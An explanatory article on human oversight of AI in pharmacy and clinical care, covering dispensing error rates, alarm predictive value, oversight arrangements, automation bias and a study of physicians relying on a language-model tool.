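# Human oversight of AI in pharmacy and clinical care: designing systems that support professional judgment

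## How medicines are checked and where AI enters the work

Human oversight of AI in pharmacy means that a pharmacist or another clinician checks, corrects or approves what an AI system proposes about a medicine. The proposal may be the wording of a label, a warning about a dose, or a judgment about whether the tablets in a bottle match the prescription. Pharmacies have long split the supply of a medicine into steps so that a second person might catch the first person's mistake. AI is now part of this process, in some places as an extra check and in others to produce a draft that a person must check.

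The whole chain is called the medication-use process. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues, 2025) divides it into prescribing, transcribing, dispensing, administration and monitoring. Community pharmacies, which serve the public directly rather than hospital wards, split dispensing into smaller steps, and AI does different work at each one.

### One prescription, step by step

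A doctor might prescribe methotrexate, 20 mg by mouth once a week, for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. At the prescribing step, the doctor assesses the patient, picks the drug and writes the order. The doctor may write the wrong strength or a drug that interacts with another, or may leave out something essential, such as the dose or the route. Prescribing software may catch some of these mistakes, but the rest reach the pharmacy.

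At the pharmacy, a technician types the order into the computer and turns the doctor's shorthand into directions that a patient can follow. This step is called data entry. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a technician who types "daily" instead of "weekly" on an order for methotrexate. The patient's blood cell counts may collapse, and the patient may die. Vague directions can also cause harm. For example, "500 mg before procedure" leaves the patient to work out how many tablets to take. A pharmacist compares the typed version with the original and sends back anything wrong. An error caught and corrected before it reaches the patient is called a near miss, and pharmacies count near misses as a measure of safety.

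The pharmacist also carries out a clinical review, which checks that the prescribed medicine, dose and combination suit the patient. For methotrexate, the pharmacist would want to know about the patient's kidneys, which clear the drug, and about other medicines, such as the antibiotic trimethoprim, that can make it more toxic. Pais and colleagues describe checking the typing and checking for interactions as parts of one stage, and a busy pharmacist may do both in the same minute. They are still different jobs, because a technician can accurately transcribe a prescription that is unsuitable for the patient.

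Next, a technician or a machine fills the container. One US mail-order pharmacy uses a robot that counts the pills into a vial, labels it, photographs the contents and caps it. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, used a year of those photographs to study the next step, product verification, in which a pharmacist looks at the pills and confirms that the medicine in the container is the one on the prescription. A container with the wrong medicine or strength is a misfill. Methotrexate, for example, comes in 2.5 mg and 10 mg tablets, so a container with the right drug may still hold four times the intended dose. Andreski, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*, describe a pilot in which technicians did product verification instead, to free pharmacists for clinical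 care.

At handover, staff confirm that the bag belongs to the person at the counter, and the pharmacist explains how to take the medicine. A patient who hears "once a week" and sees "daily" on the label may catch an error that two professionals missed. There are fewer checks after that. In hospital a nurse gives the dose, but at home the patient takes it without a professional present, which is why El Hajj and colleagues describe the community pharmacy as often the last check before someone takes the drug. The prescriber is mainly responsible for monitoring. For methotrexate, the prescriber orders regular blood tests and changes the dose if the results are abnormal.

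### How many prescriptions, and how many errors

The usual figure for dispensing errors in US community pharmacies, 1.5% of prescriptions, comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA* (Campbell, Patel and colleagues, 2018), which pooled studies from 1993 to 2015. A newer and wider meta-analysis, *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2024), found almost the same rate, 1.6%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 2.1%. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the 62 studies in the newer analysis reported rates from 0 to 33.3%, and 44 of them took place in hospitals. The studies also calculated rates differently, dividing errors by items dispensed, doses or patients.

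The measured error rate depends as much on how researchers look for errors as on the denominator they choose. Campbell and colleagues found that the detection method significantly changed the rate. Staff who report their own mistakes, for example, can report only those they notice. El Hajj and colleagues reviewed 73 studies from around the world and found that the rates varied too much to give a single global rate. The American Public Health Association (APHA) says that nobody has a clear picture of how often outpatient dispensing errors happen, what they cost, or how much staffing affects them. The 1.5% figure is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether a particular pharmacy's new software has helped, although it is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate.

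Workload figures need similar care. Lester and colleagues put the average US community pharmacy's workload at about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, but their figure comes from the National Community Pharmacists Association (NCPA), which represents independent pharmacies, so it excludes the large chains. Independents make up nearly 37% of US retail pharmacies according to NCPA (2026), and the workload at a busy chain store may be quite different. NCPA (2025) reported 59,644 prescriptions per store for 2023 and 67,601 for 2024, or roughly 1,150 and 1,300 a week, and suggested that pharmacy closures may have pushed patients towards the remaining stores.

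A pharmacy that fills 1,300 prescriptions a week with an error rate of 1.5% makes about 20 errors a week. Most do no harm. El Hajj and colleagues cite estimates that about 1 in 100 medication errors injures a patient and that 7 in 100 could. If those proportions hold for dispensing errors, which is uncertain, an average independent pharmacy would injure someone about ten times a year.

Lester and colleagues also write that pharmacists spend 30 to 48% of their time verifying medicines, which is probably too high for verification alone. The lower figure comes from a study of 24 Australian pharmacists. *Pharmacist's time spent* (Karia, Norman and colleagues, 2022) timed their work over 274 hours and found that dispensing took about a third of it, but the category covered all handling of medicines and prescriptions, including packing blister packs. An older US survey quoted by NACDS, the association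 of chain drug stores, also measured dispensing as a whole, at 55% of pharmacists' time in 2009 and 49% in 2014. The range is more useful as an upper limit on the time faster verification could save.

### Three kinds of software

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Three different technologies can produce messages that look the same on a screen, and they go wrong in different ways.

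The oldest kind of checking software uses rules written by a pharmacist or programmer. It raises a warning whenever a prescription meets a specified condition, such as methotrexate prescribed daily or two drugs from the same class. These rules are used mainly at prescribing and clinical review. Barcode scanning applies the same idea at the filling step by checking whether the code on the stock bottle matches the prescription. A rule behaves the same way every time, and anyone can look up why it raised a warning. However, rules also raise warnings about problems the doctor has already considered, and they miss any danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

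*Shifting patterns in clinical pharmacy interventions*, a recent study of a Brazilian hospital, compares stays before and after its pharmacists began using Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that uses rules to check orders for problems of this kind. Pharmacists' interventions over prescriptions rose from 2.15 to 2.42 per stay. The mix of interventions changed more. The share of stays with an intervention over duplicate therapy rose from 54.5% to 68.2%, while the share with one over dosing fell from 54.8% to 44.6%. The hospital had also extended its clinical pharmacy service by three hours a day and had slightly more pharmacists, so the changes cannot be attributed to the software alone. Still, it is plausible that pharmacists found more duplicates because the software flagged them.

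Krol, in *Applications of AI in pharmacy practice*, describes machine learning as creating models from existing data, so developers do not have to write the conditions by hand. They give the program many past examples with the right answers attached, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. For product verification, the examples are photographs of pills. Lester and colleagues had 432,734 of them for the model in their pill-recognition experiment, with a median of 540 per product and a range from 3 to more than 12,000. A model built on such data is likely to be least reliable on the medicines with the fewest examples, which may also be the ones pharmacists seldom handle. When the examples are patient records, the same technique can estimate which patients run a high risk of harm from their medicines. The output is usually a probability, and someone has to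 decide how high it must be before the software raises an alarm.

Large language models, the third kind, train on large amounts of text and can read and write it. They suit the steps where information arrives as prose. Amazon Pharmacy tried one at data entry in a system called MEDIC, which drafts the directions for the label and stops when fixed rules find a conflict. The characteristic fault of these models is hallucination, which is fabricated content that sounds confident. When software misreads a pill, the pharmacist still has a picture to compare, but they cannot tell an invented dosing frequency in a well-written sentence from a correct one without checking the original prescription.

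Health systems are now buying AI tools faster than they are using them to check medicines. Mount Sinai, a large hospital group in New York, adopted AI for the paperwork around medicines before using it in pharmacists' clinical judgments. Becker's Hospital Review reported in early 2026 that the group had launched AI for prior authorization, the process of getting an insurer to agree to pay for a medicine. It had also deployed ambient AI, which records a consultation and drafts the notes, and planned to extend it to pharmacists in outpatient clinics and those who look after patients moving between settings. Its pharmacy leaders were still evaluating AI for verifying inpatient orders and identifying high-risk patients, and were considering it for working out what medicines a newly admitted patient actually takes.

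### What an alarm is worth

How good a check is depends on four numbers that are easy to confuse. Suppose that 1,000 prescriptions reach a checking system and 15 of them contain an error. This uses the published rate of 1.5% for convenience, but that rate counts errors left after pharmacists have checked, so the true number reaching a check may well be higher. The system flags 12 of the 15, along with 49 prescriptions that contain no error.

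| | Prescription wrong | Prescription right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| No alarm | 3 | 936 | 939 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of prescriptions that are wrong, here 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. Sensitivity is the share of wrong prescriptions that set off an alarm, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of right prescriptions that set one off, here 49 out of 985, or about 5%. Positive predictive value, the measure a pharmacist notices during a shift, is the share of alarms that are justified, here 12 out of 61, or about 20%.

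So a system that catches four errors in five, and leaves 95% of good prescriptions alone, is wrong four times out of five when it raises an alarm. Nothing in the software is broken. Right prescriptions outnumber wrong ones by 66 to 1, and a small percentage of a large number swamps a large percentage of a small one. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

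If only 1 prescription in 1,000 were wrong, the same system would raise about 63 alarms for each real error it found. Its makers could reduce the number of alarms by raising the probability threshold, but the system would then miss some of the 12 errors it now catches. Only a model that better distinguishes right from wrong prescriptions can catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms.

### The price of another check

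At 1,300 prescriptions a week, the system in the table would catch about 16 errors and raise about 64 false alarms. The median task in Karia and colleagues' observations lasted 1 minute 22 seconds. If each false alarm took that long, clearing all 64 would take nearly an hour and a half a week. That seems worthwhile to catch 16 errors, provided the pharmacist would otherwise have missed them and checks the sixtieth alarm as carefully as the first. Clinicians override many of the warnings they already get, so the second condition is not safe to assume.

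The hour and a half also leaves less time for other work. The Australian pharmacists were often interrupted and often did two things at once, and more than half the time the observed pharmacist had no other pharmacist to share the work with. Counselling patients took 15% of the observed time and services such as vaccination less than 2%. *Evaluation of Work Activities for Pharmacists in Community Pharmacy Settings* (Schenkelberg, Bakken and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 1,971 community pharmacists in the United States. Over three quarters said they were spending more time on vaccinations than before the pandemic, on top of their normal work. Cathleen Mathew, one of Mount Sinai's pharmacy directors, said of AI, "We don’t want to make extra work; that defeats the purpose."

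An extra check can catch an error that would have hurt someone, but it also takes time and attention from the next patient, whose prescription may also contain an error. If the pharmacist skims the AI's output to save time, having two checks may be little better than having one.

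## What human oversight means and what it requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence how it runs or what effects it has. They see its main purpose as reducing risk. A pharmacist who oversees an AI system must therefore be able to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, and stop or correct the problem before it hurts the patient.

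Apixaban, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, is a good test case. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US prescribing information halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine (a sign of how well the kidneys work) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Too much apixaban can cause serious bleeding, and too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg for an 83-year-old woman who weighs 57 kg and has normal kidneys. She should get 2.5 mg, but an AI system that checks doses passes the prescription because the pharmacy's record still shows her weight from four years ago, 66 kg.

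To catch this error, the pharmacist needs information (the patient's current weight, or at least the date of the old one), competence (knowing the rule), time to ask the patient or call the doctor, and authority to hold a prescription that the software has passed. In a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list nearly the same requirements for medical AI in general: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene.

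Sterz and colleagues also set conditions on the overseer's state of mind. Besides power over the outcome and sufficient knowledge, they require self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. A pharmacist at the end of a twelve-hour shift may know the apixaban rule and still overlook the patient's weight. A pharmacist whose manager counts prescriptions per hour has a reason not to look for problems. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the same pharmacist may oversee label wording adequately and kidney dosing poorly.

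### How oversight fails

If the screen shows only "dose appropriate", there is nothing for the pharmacist to notice. Some errors are much easier to see than others. A pharmacist can see the wrong tablet in a photograph, but a predicted bleeding risk of 3% that should have been 9% looks like any other number. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, ties error detection to how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work.

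Competence has to cover the software as well as the medicine. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that clinicians are poorly prepared to oversee AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes one of his examples, an algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A radiologist could be an expert on pneumonia and not suspect this. Similarly, a pharmacist may know the apixaban rule but not know that the software uses the last recorded weight, however old it is.

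A person overseeing an automated system may have no time to intervene. The Parliament Magazine describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. After driving itself for just under 20 minutes, the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to take over. Pharmacists usually have minutes, but a call to a doctor's office can use up all of them while a queue forms. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure and other factors often reduce oversight in health care to cursory approval.

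Clinicians may have the authority to override an AI tool but find it too burdensome to use. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool turns out to be right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they believe they could not explain the override well. They also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work. In a pharmacy, an example would be a "hold" button that does not stop the filling robot.

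### Four ways to divide a dose check

In the most familiar arrangement, called copilot mode, the AI proposes and a clinician decides each case. The software reads the woman's record, marks 5 mg as suitable and prepares the label, and the pharmacist accepts or rejects the result. The pharmacist starts from a finished answer and has to find a reason to doubt it.

Alternatively, a person decides and the AI checks. The pharmacist asks the woman what she weighs, works out 2.5 mg, and only then sees the software's answer. The disagreement reveals the old weight. If the pharmacist had forgotten the rule, the software might have caught the mistake. This arrangement takes the most professional time, because the pharmacist does the whole task on every prescription.

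The AI can also sort cases by risk, so that it clears the straightforward ones and a person reviews the rest. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes software that does this for prostate MRI scans. Its cautious pathway for ruling out disease sends uncertain scans to manual review. Conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues discuss, is one way to sort cases. The program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains one answer, the software acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses. For the woman on apixaban, a program that considered how old the weight record was might return both 2.5 mg and 5 mg and send the case to the pharmacist. A program that treated 66 kg as current would return only 5 mg, which would go through without a pharmacist's review. The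 95% holds on average over cases like those the developers used to calibrate the program, so it isn't guaranteed for patients with outdated records.

Finally, in autonomous mode, the AI's decisions take effect without a person reviewing each case, and people audit a sample of them. Utah has piloted something close to this for prescription renewals. If pharmacists audit 5% of prescriptions, there is a 1 in 20 chance that anyone looks at the woman's, and she may have been bleeding for a week by then. An audit mainly protects later patients, by exposing a pattern of errors. Ruling out a modest error rate also takes a large sample. If 1% of decisions were wrong, an auditor who drew 300 at random would find no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean audits, nearly a quarter of the work at a pharmacy that fills 1,300 prescriptions a week, support only the claim that the error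 rate is below about 1%.

People often describe oversight arrangements by where the person stands relative to a loop. In the taxonomy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These labels are useful but coarse. A pharmacist who approves the AI's draft and one who works out the dose before seeing the AI's answer are both "in the loop", but they would catch different errors.

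### Support and replacement come in degrees

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a finer description. They divide a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and ask how far to automate each one. The apixaban check divides like this:

| | AI drafts, person approves | Person decides, AI checks | AI sorts by risk | AI acts, people audit |
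|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect age, weight and creatinine | AI | Both, separately | AI, then pharmacist for uncertain cases | AI |
| Apply the dosing rule | AI | Both, separately | AI, then pharmacist for uncertain cases | AI |
| Choose the dose to supply | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | AI for clear cases, pharmacist for the rest | AI |
| Release or hold the prescription | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | AI for clear cases, pharmacist for the rest | AI |

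Pharmacists choose the dose, so a vendor could truthfully say that the drafting system supports them. But the software has replaced them in collecting the information, which is where this error arose. If pharmacists opened the record themselves, the same product would be doing less of their job.

Each function can also be automated to a different extent. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help, through one that suggests an action and carries it out if the person agrees, to one that acts and ignores the person. In a 2020 paper hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. He thinks good design can increase both automation and human control. For example, software that collected the woman's weight automatically and displayed "66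 kg, recorded four years ago" in large type would automate more of the work and make it easier for the pharmacist to overrule the software.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose that 1,000 prescriptions contain errors. A pharmacist working alone misses 20% of them, or 200, and an AI misses 5%, or 50. If their misses are independent, the pharmacist misses a fifth of the 50 that the AI missed, so 10 get past both:

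0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

If the pharmacist catches only what the AI flags, all 50 errors that the AI misses get through, which is 5%. The patient is still safer than with the pharmacist alone, but the pharmacist has added nothing to the AI. The rate is 5% only if the pharmacist acts on every correct flag. A pharmacist who dismisses a tenth of them lets another 95 errors through, for a total of 14.5%, and the pair does worse than the AI would alone.

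More generally:

share missed by both = share the AI misses × share of those errors that the person also misses

The last term determines how much protection the person adds, and it can't be worked out from the person's overall miss rate alone. It can rise even if the two checkers don't influence each other. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 errors are hard to spot. The pharmacist misses 80 of the hard ones and 120 of the other 900, while the AI misses 40 and 10. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 5%. But if their misses are independent within each group, about 32 hard errors and 1 easy one get past both. The pair then misses 3.3% of errors, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying the overall rates. Outdated records have the same effect. If the pharmacist and the AI both rely on an outdated weight of 66 kg, they will both approve 5 mg, even if they reason independently.

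Hospital nurses have long double-checked medications, with discouraging results. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observational data in which nurses carried out more than 90% of required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most of the others were primed, meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Double checks can also be incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, and only 48% checked the dose.

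*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises an earlier systematic review, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it, so they provide little evidence of what an independent check could achieve. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work directly from the original order and look at the first nurse's verification only afterwards. The equivalent for a pharmacist is to review the prescription and the patient before reading the AI's summary of them.

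### A pharmacist who approves everything

Suppose that for a month a pharmacist approves every prescription the AI approves. The record alone cannot show whether this is oversight, because a pharmacist who clicked "approve" without reading would leave the same log as a careful one in a month when the AI happened to make no wrong approvals. Such a month is possible because wrong approvals are rare. If the pharmacy handles 1,300 prescriptions a week, 1.5% of them are wrong, and the AI misses 5% of errors, it would wrongly approve about four prescriptions in the month. Even a perfect pharmacist would disagree with it only about four times in roughly 5,000 prescriptions.

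If the AI had approved something wrong, the careful pharmacist would probably have stopped it, while the one who just clicks "approve" would have let it through. Only the first is exercising oversight, whatever their job titles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions for human control. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to a person's reasons, and tracing means that someone can connect the behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. Tracking fails with the clicking pharmacist, because nothing they think about a prescription affects whether the patient gets it. Tracing may still appear to hold because their name is on the approval.

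A pharmacist's impression that a check went well is also weak evidence that it did. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A pharmacist can fail in the same way by opening the woman's record and carefully reading "66 kg" without checking the date.

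Some regulators judge oversight by how often a person disagrees with an algorithm, and treat someone who agrees too often as no safeguard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that overrides are weak evidence of effective oversight, because people often override good advice. A pharmacist could meet an override target by rejecting correct prescriptions. Testing pharmacists with planted errors is far more informative. A pharmacist who normally catches 80% of such errors would approve all five in a set of five about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). Someone who approves all five is almost certainly not checking, or not checking for that kind of error.

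### Green's argument

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, was writing about courts, police and welfare agencies, but his argument applies to any institution that makes a risky tool acceptable by putting a person beside it. By oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies let institutions use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
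2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can usually tell good outputs from bad ones and correct the bad ones.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. So the condition leaves much of the harm in place.
5. Meanwhile it reassures lawmakers and the public, and shifts blame from those who chose the algorithm to those who used it.
6. Therefore, requiring human oversight can legitimise tools that nobody should have adopted.

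Green surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of those seven defines the term precisely.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Some of the evidence for it concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also err by overriding algorithms. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode a risk algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. Green also expects problems because institutions buy algorithms to predict better than people do, and then ask those people to judge the predictions, which is harder than making their own.

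For the fifth premise, he cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Toro-Tobon and colleagues see blame shifting in the same way in medicine, from developers to doctors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, likewise consider clinicians' vigilance an unreliable safeguard.

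Green's argument is strong against a policy that only says "a person will check," but weaker as a general claim about people, because the third premise is more plausible for some tasks than for others. A judge who sees a risk score cannot look up the right answer, whereas a pharmacist can compare a typed label with the original prescription, which is easier than deciphering the prescription from scratch. Even in Green's own material, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues read the literature as mixed and suggest measures that may help, such as training people on real system errors or giving them fewer cases to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the empirical work uses artificial verification tasks, which should lower confidence in both Green's third premise and the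 proposed remedies.

Others accept the third premise and conclude that the person should be removed. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that once AI reliably beats physicians at a task, adding a physician back tends to make outcomes worse. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. If the essay is right about a given task, the human check on that task does more harm than good. But someone has to show that the AI is better at the task with the records and patients it will be used on.

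### Testing whether oversight works

Green proposes that institutions ask how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that decision. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make it. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the two mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. For example, applying the apixaban weight rule takes little discretion, while deciding whether a frail patient who keeps falling should take the drug at all takes a lot.

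Human oversight must also pass a test before the institution adopts it. Green suggests experimenting first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, then with practitioners, and monitoring once the tool is in use. For government agencies, he adds public review and approval, which has no obvious counterpart in a private pharmacy.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts tests like these with checklists. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. The pharmacist who approves everything could meet every item. An empirical test would measure whether overseers at work detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly over a set period.

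When a pharmacy tests oversight by planting errors, they should resemble the ones the AI misses, such as doses based on old weights, rather than obvious ones like a tenfold overdose. Staff should encounter them during ordinary shifts, with someone ready to intercept every planted prescription before handover. The test also has to count correct prescriptions that the pharmacist rejects, or a pharmacist could pass by rejecting everything. It needs a fair number of cases, because a pharmacist who catches 24 of 30 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

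Few independent pharmacies could run such a test well. Price makes a similar point about small and poorly funded hospitals, which lack the staff and expertise to test AI locally and so rely on their clinicians instead. In the short term, he would give those clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. A small pharmacy would then have evidence of how the software performs when the pharmacist misses its mistakes.

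## How clinicians rely on AI advice, rightly and wrongly

Trust is what a person believes about an AI system, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. A pharmacist may say she distrusts the dosing software but still approve whatever it approves because the queue is long, while a colleague may praise the software but recalculate every dose. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust will therefore learn little about what they do when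 the AI is wrong.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires clinicians to tell right advice from wrong. Accepting the right proportion of recommendations is not enough. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 5 are wrong, and a pharmacist accepts 95. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but she may have accepted all 5 wrong recommendations and rejected 5 right ones.

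### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them.

A pharmacist makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice from the software. For example, she might halve a correct dose because the software recommends it for poor kidney function, although the latest blood test shows that the kidneys are normal. She makes an omission error when she overlooks a problem because the software didn't warn her. For example, a patient who gets methotrexate from a hospital might bring in a prescription for trimethoprim. The pharmacy's record doesn't list the methotrexate, so the software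 shows no warning about the interaction, and the pharmacist doesn't ask what else the patient takes. Omission errors are harder to catch because there is no recommendation on the screen to question. They are also harder to study. The experiments below mostly offered clinicians a recommendation for each case, so they provide much more evidence about following wrong advice than about overlooking problems when no warning appears.

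Both errors predate language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. A pharmacist who received one of those anticoagulant prescriptions might have found the dose correct for atrial fibrillation, even though the patient did not have it.

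### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy can hide how people use advice. If a clinician and an AI system reach the same answer, the clinician's final decision doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two measures that count only cases in which one of them is right and the other is wrong:

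relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong

The 83-year-old woman from the previous section weighs 57 kg and should get 2.5 mg of apixaban. If the pharmacist first chooses 5 mg and the software recommends 2.5 mg, the case counts towards the first measure, and the pharmacist scores higher by switching to 2.5 mg. If the pharmacist first chooses 2.5 mg and the software recommends 5 mg, the case counts towards the second measure, and the pharmacist scores higher by keeping 2.5 mg.

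Ideally both measures would be 100%. A pharmacist who always follows the software scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Reporting only one measure would make one of these pharmacists look perfect.

Measures of reliance need a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, which ordinary work in copilot mode does not produce. They also assume that the value of advice lies in the final answer. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations based on trust, reliance and performance at the AI's own task often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a dose warning might prompt a pharmacist to phone the ward, learn that the patient's kidneys are recovering, and leave the dose unchanged. The measures would record that she did not follow the advice, although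 the call may have been worth making.

### What 46 physicians did with CORA's advice

The most thorough published use of these measures with physicians is in dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches medical texts for relevant passages, uses them to answer a question and displays them as citations. For the study with physicians, they used Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

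The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. With CORA's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The full set of outcomes looks like this, with the last two rows worked out by subtraction from the published totals:

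| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

The physicians accepted 110 of CORA's 171 corrections (relative AI reliance, 64.3%) and kept 31 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted (relative self-reliance, 64.6%). They were clearly not just copying CORA, because then relative self-reliance would have been close to zero. But they missed about a third of the corrections and gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

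In 17 of the 23 cases where physicians abandoned a right answer, CORA had given wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so the physician was not following the AI by changing it. Second thoughts or a slip may explain those changes.

Physicians lost more right answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians who accepted its answer every time would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved. By using their own judgment, they kept 31 right answers where CORA was wrong, but they lost 61 by rejecting good advice and 6 by abandoning a right answer that CORA shared. This does not justify blind acceptance for medicines, because a wrongly accepted dose may do far more harm than a wrongly rejected one. But a hospital worried only about over-reliance would have overlooked the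 larger source of error in this study.

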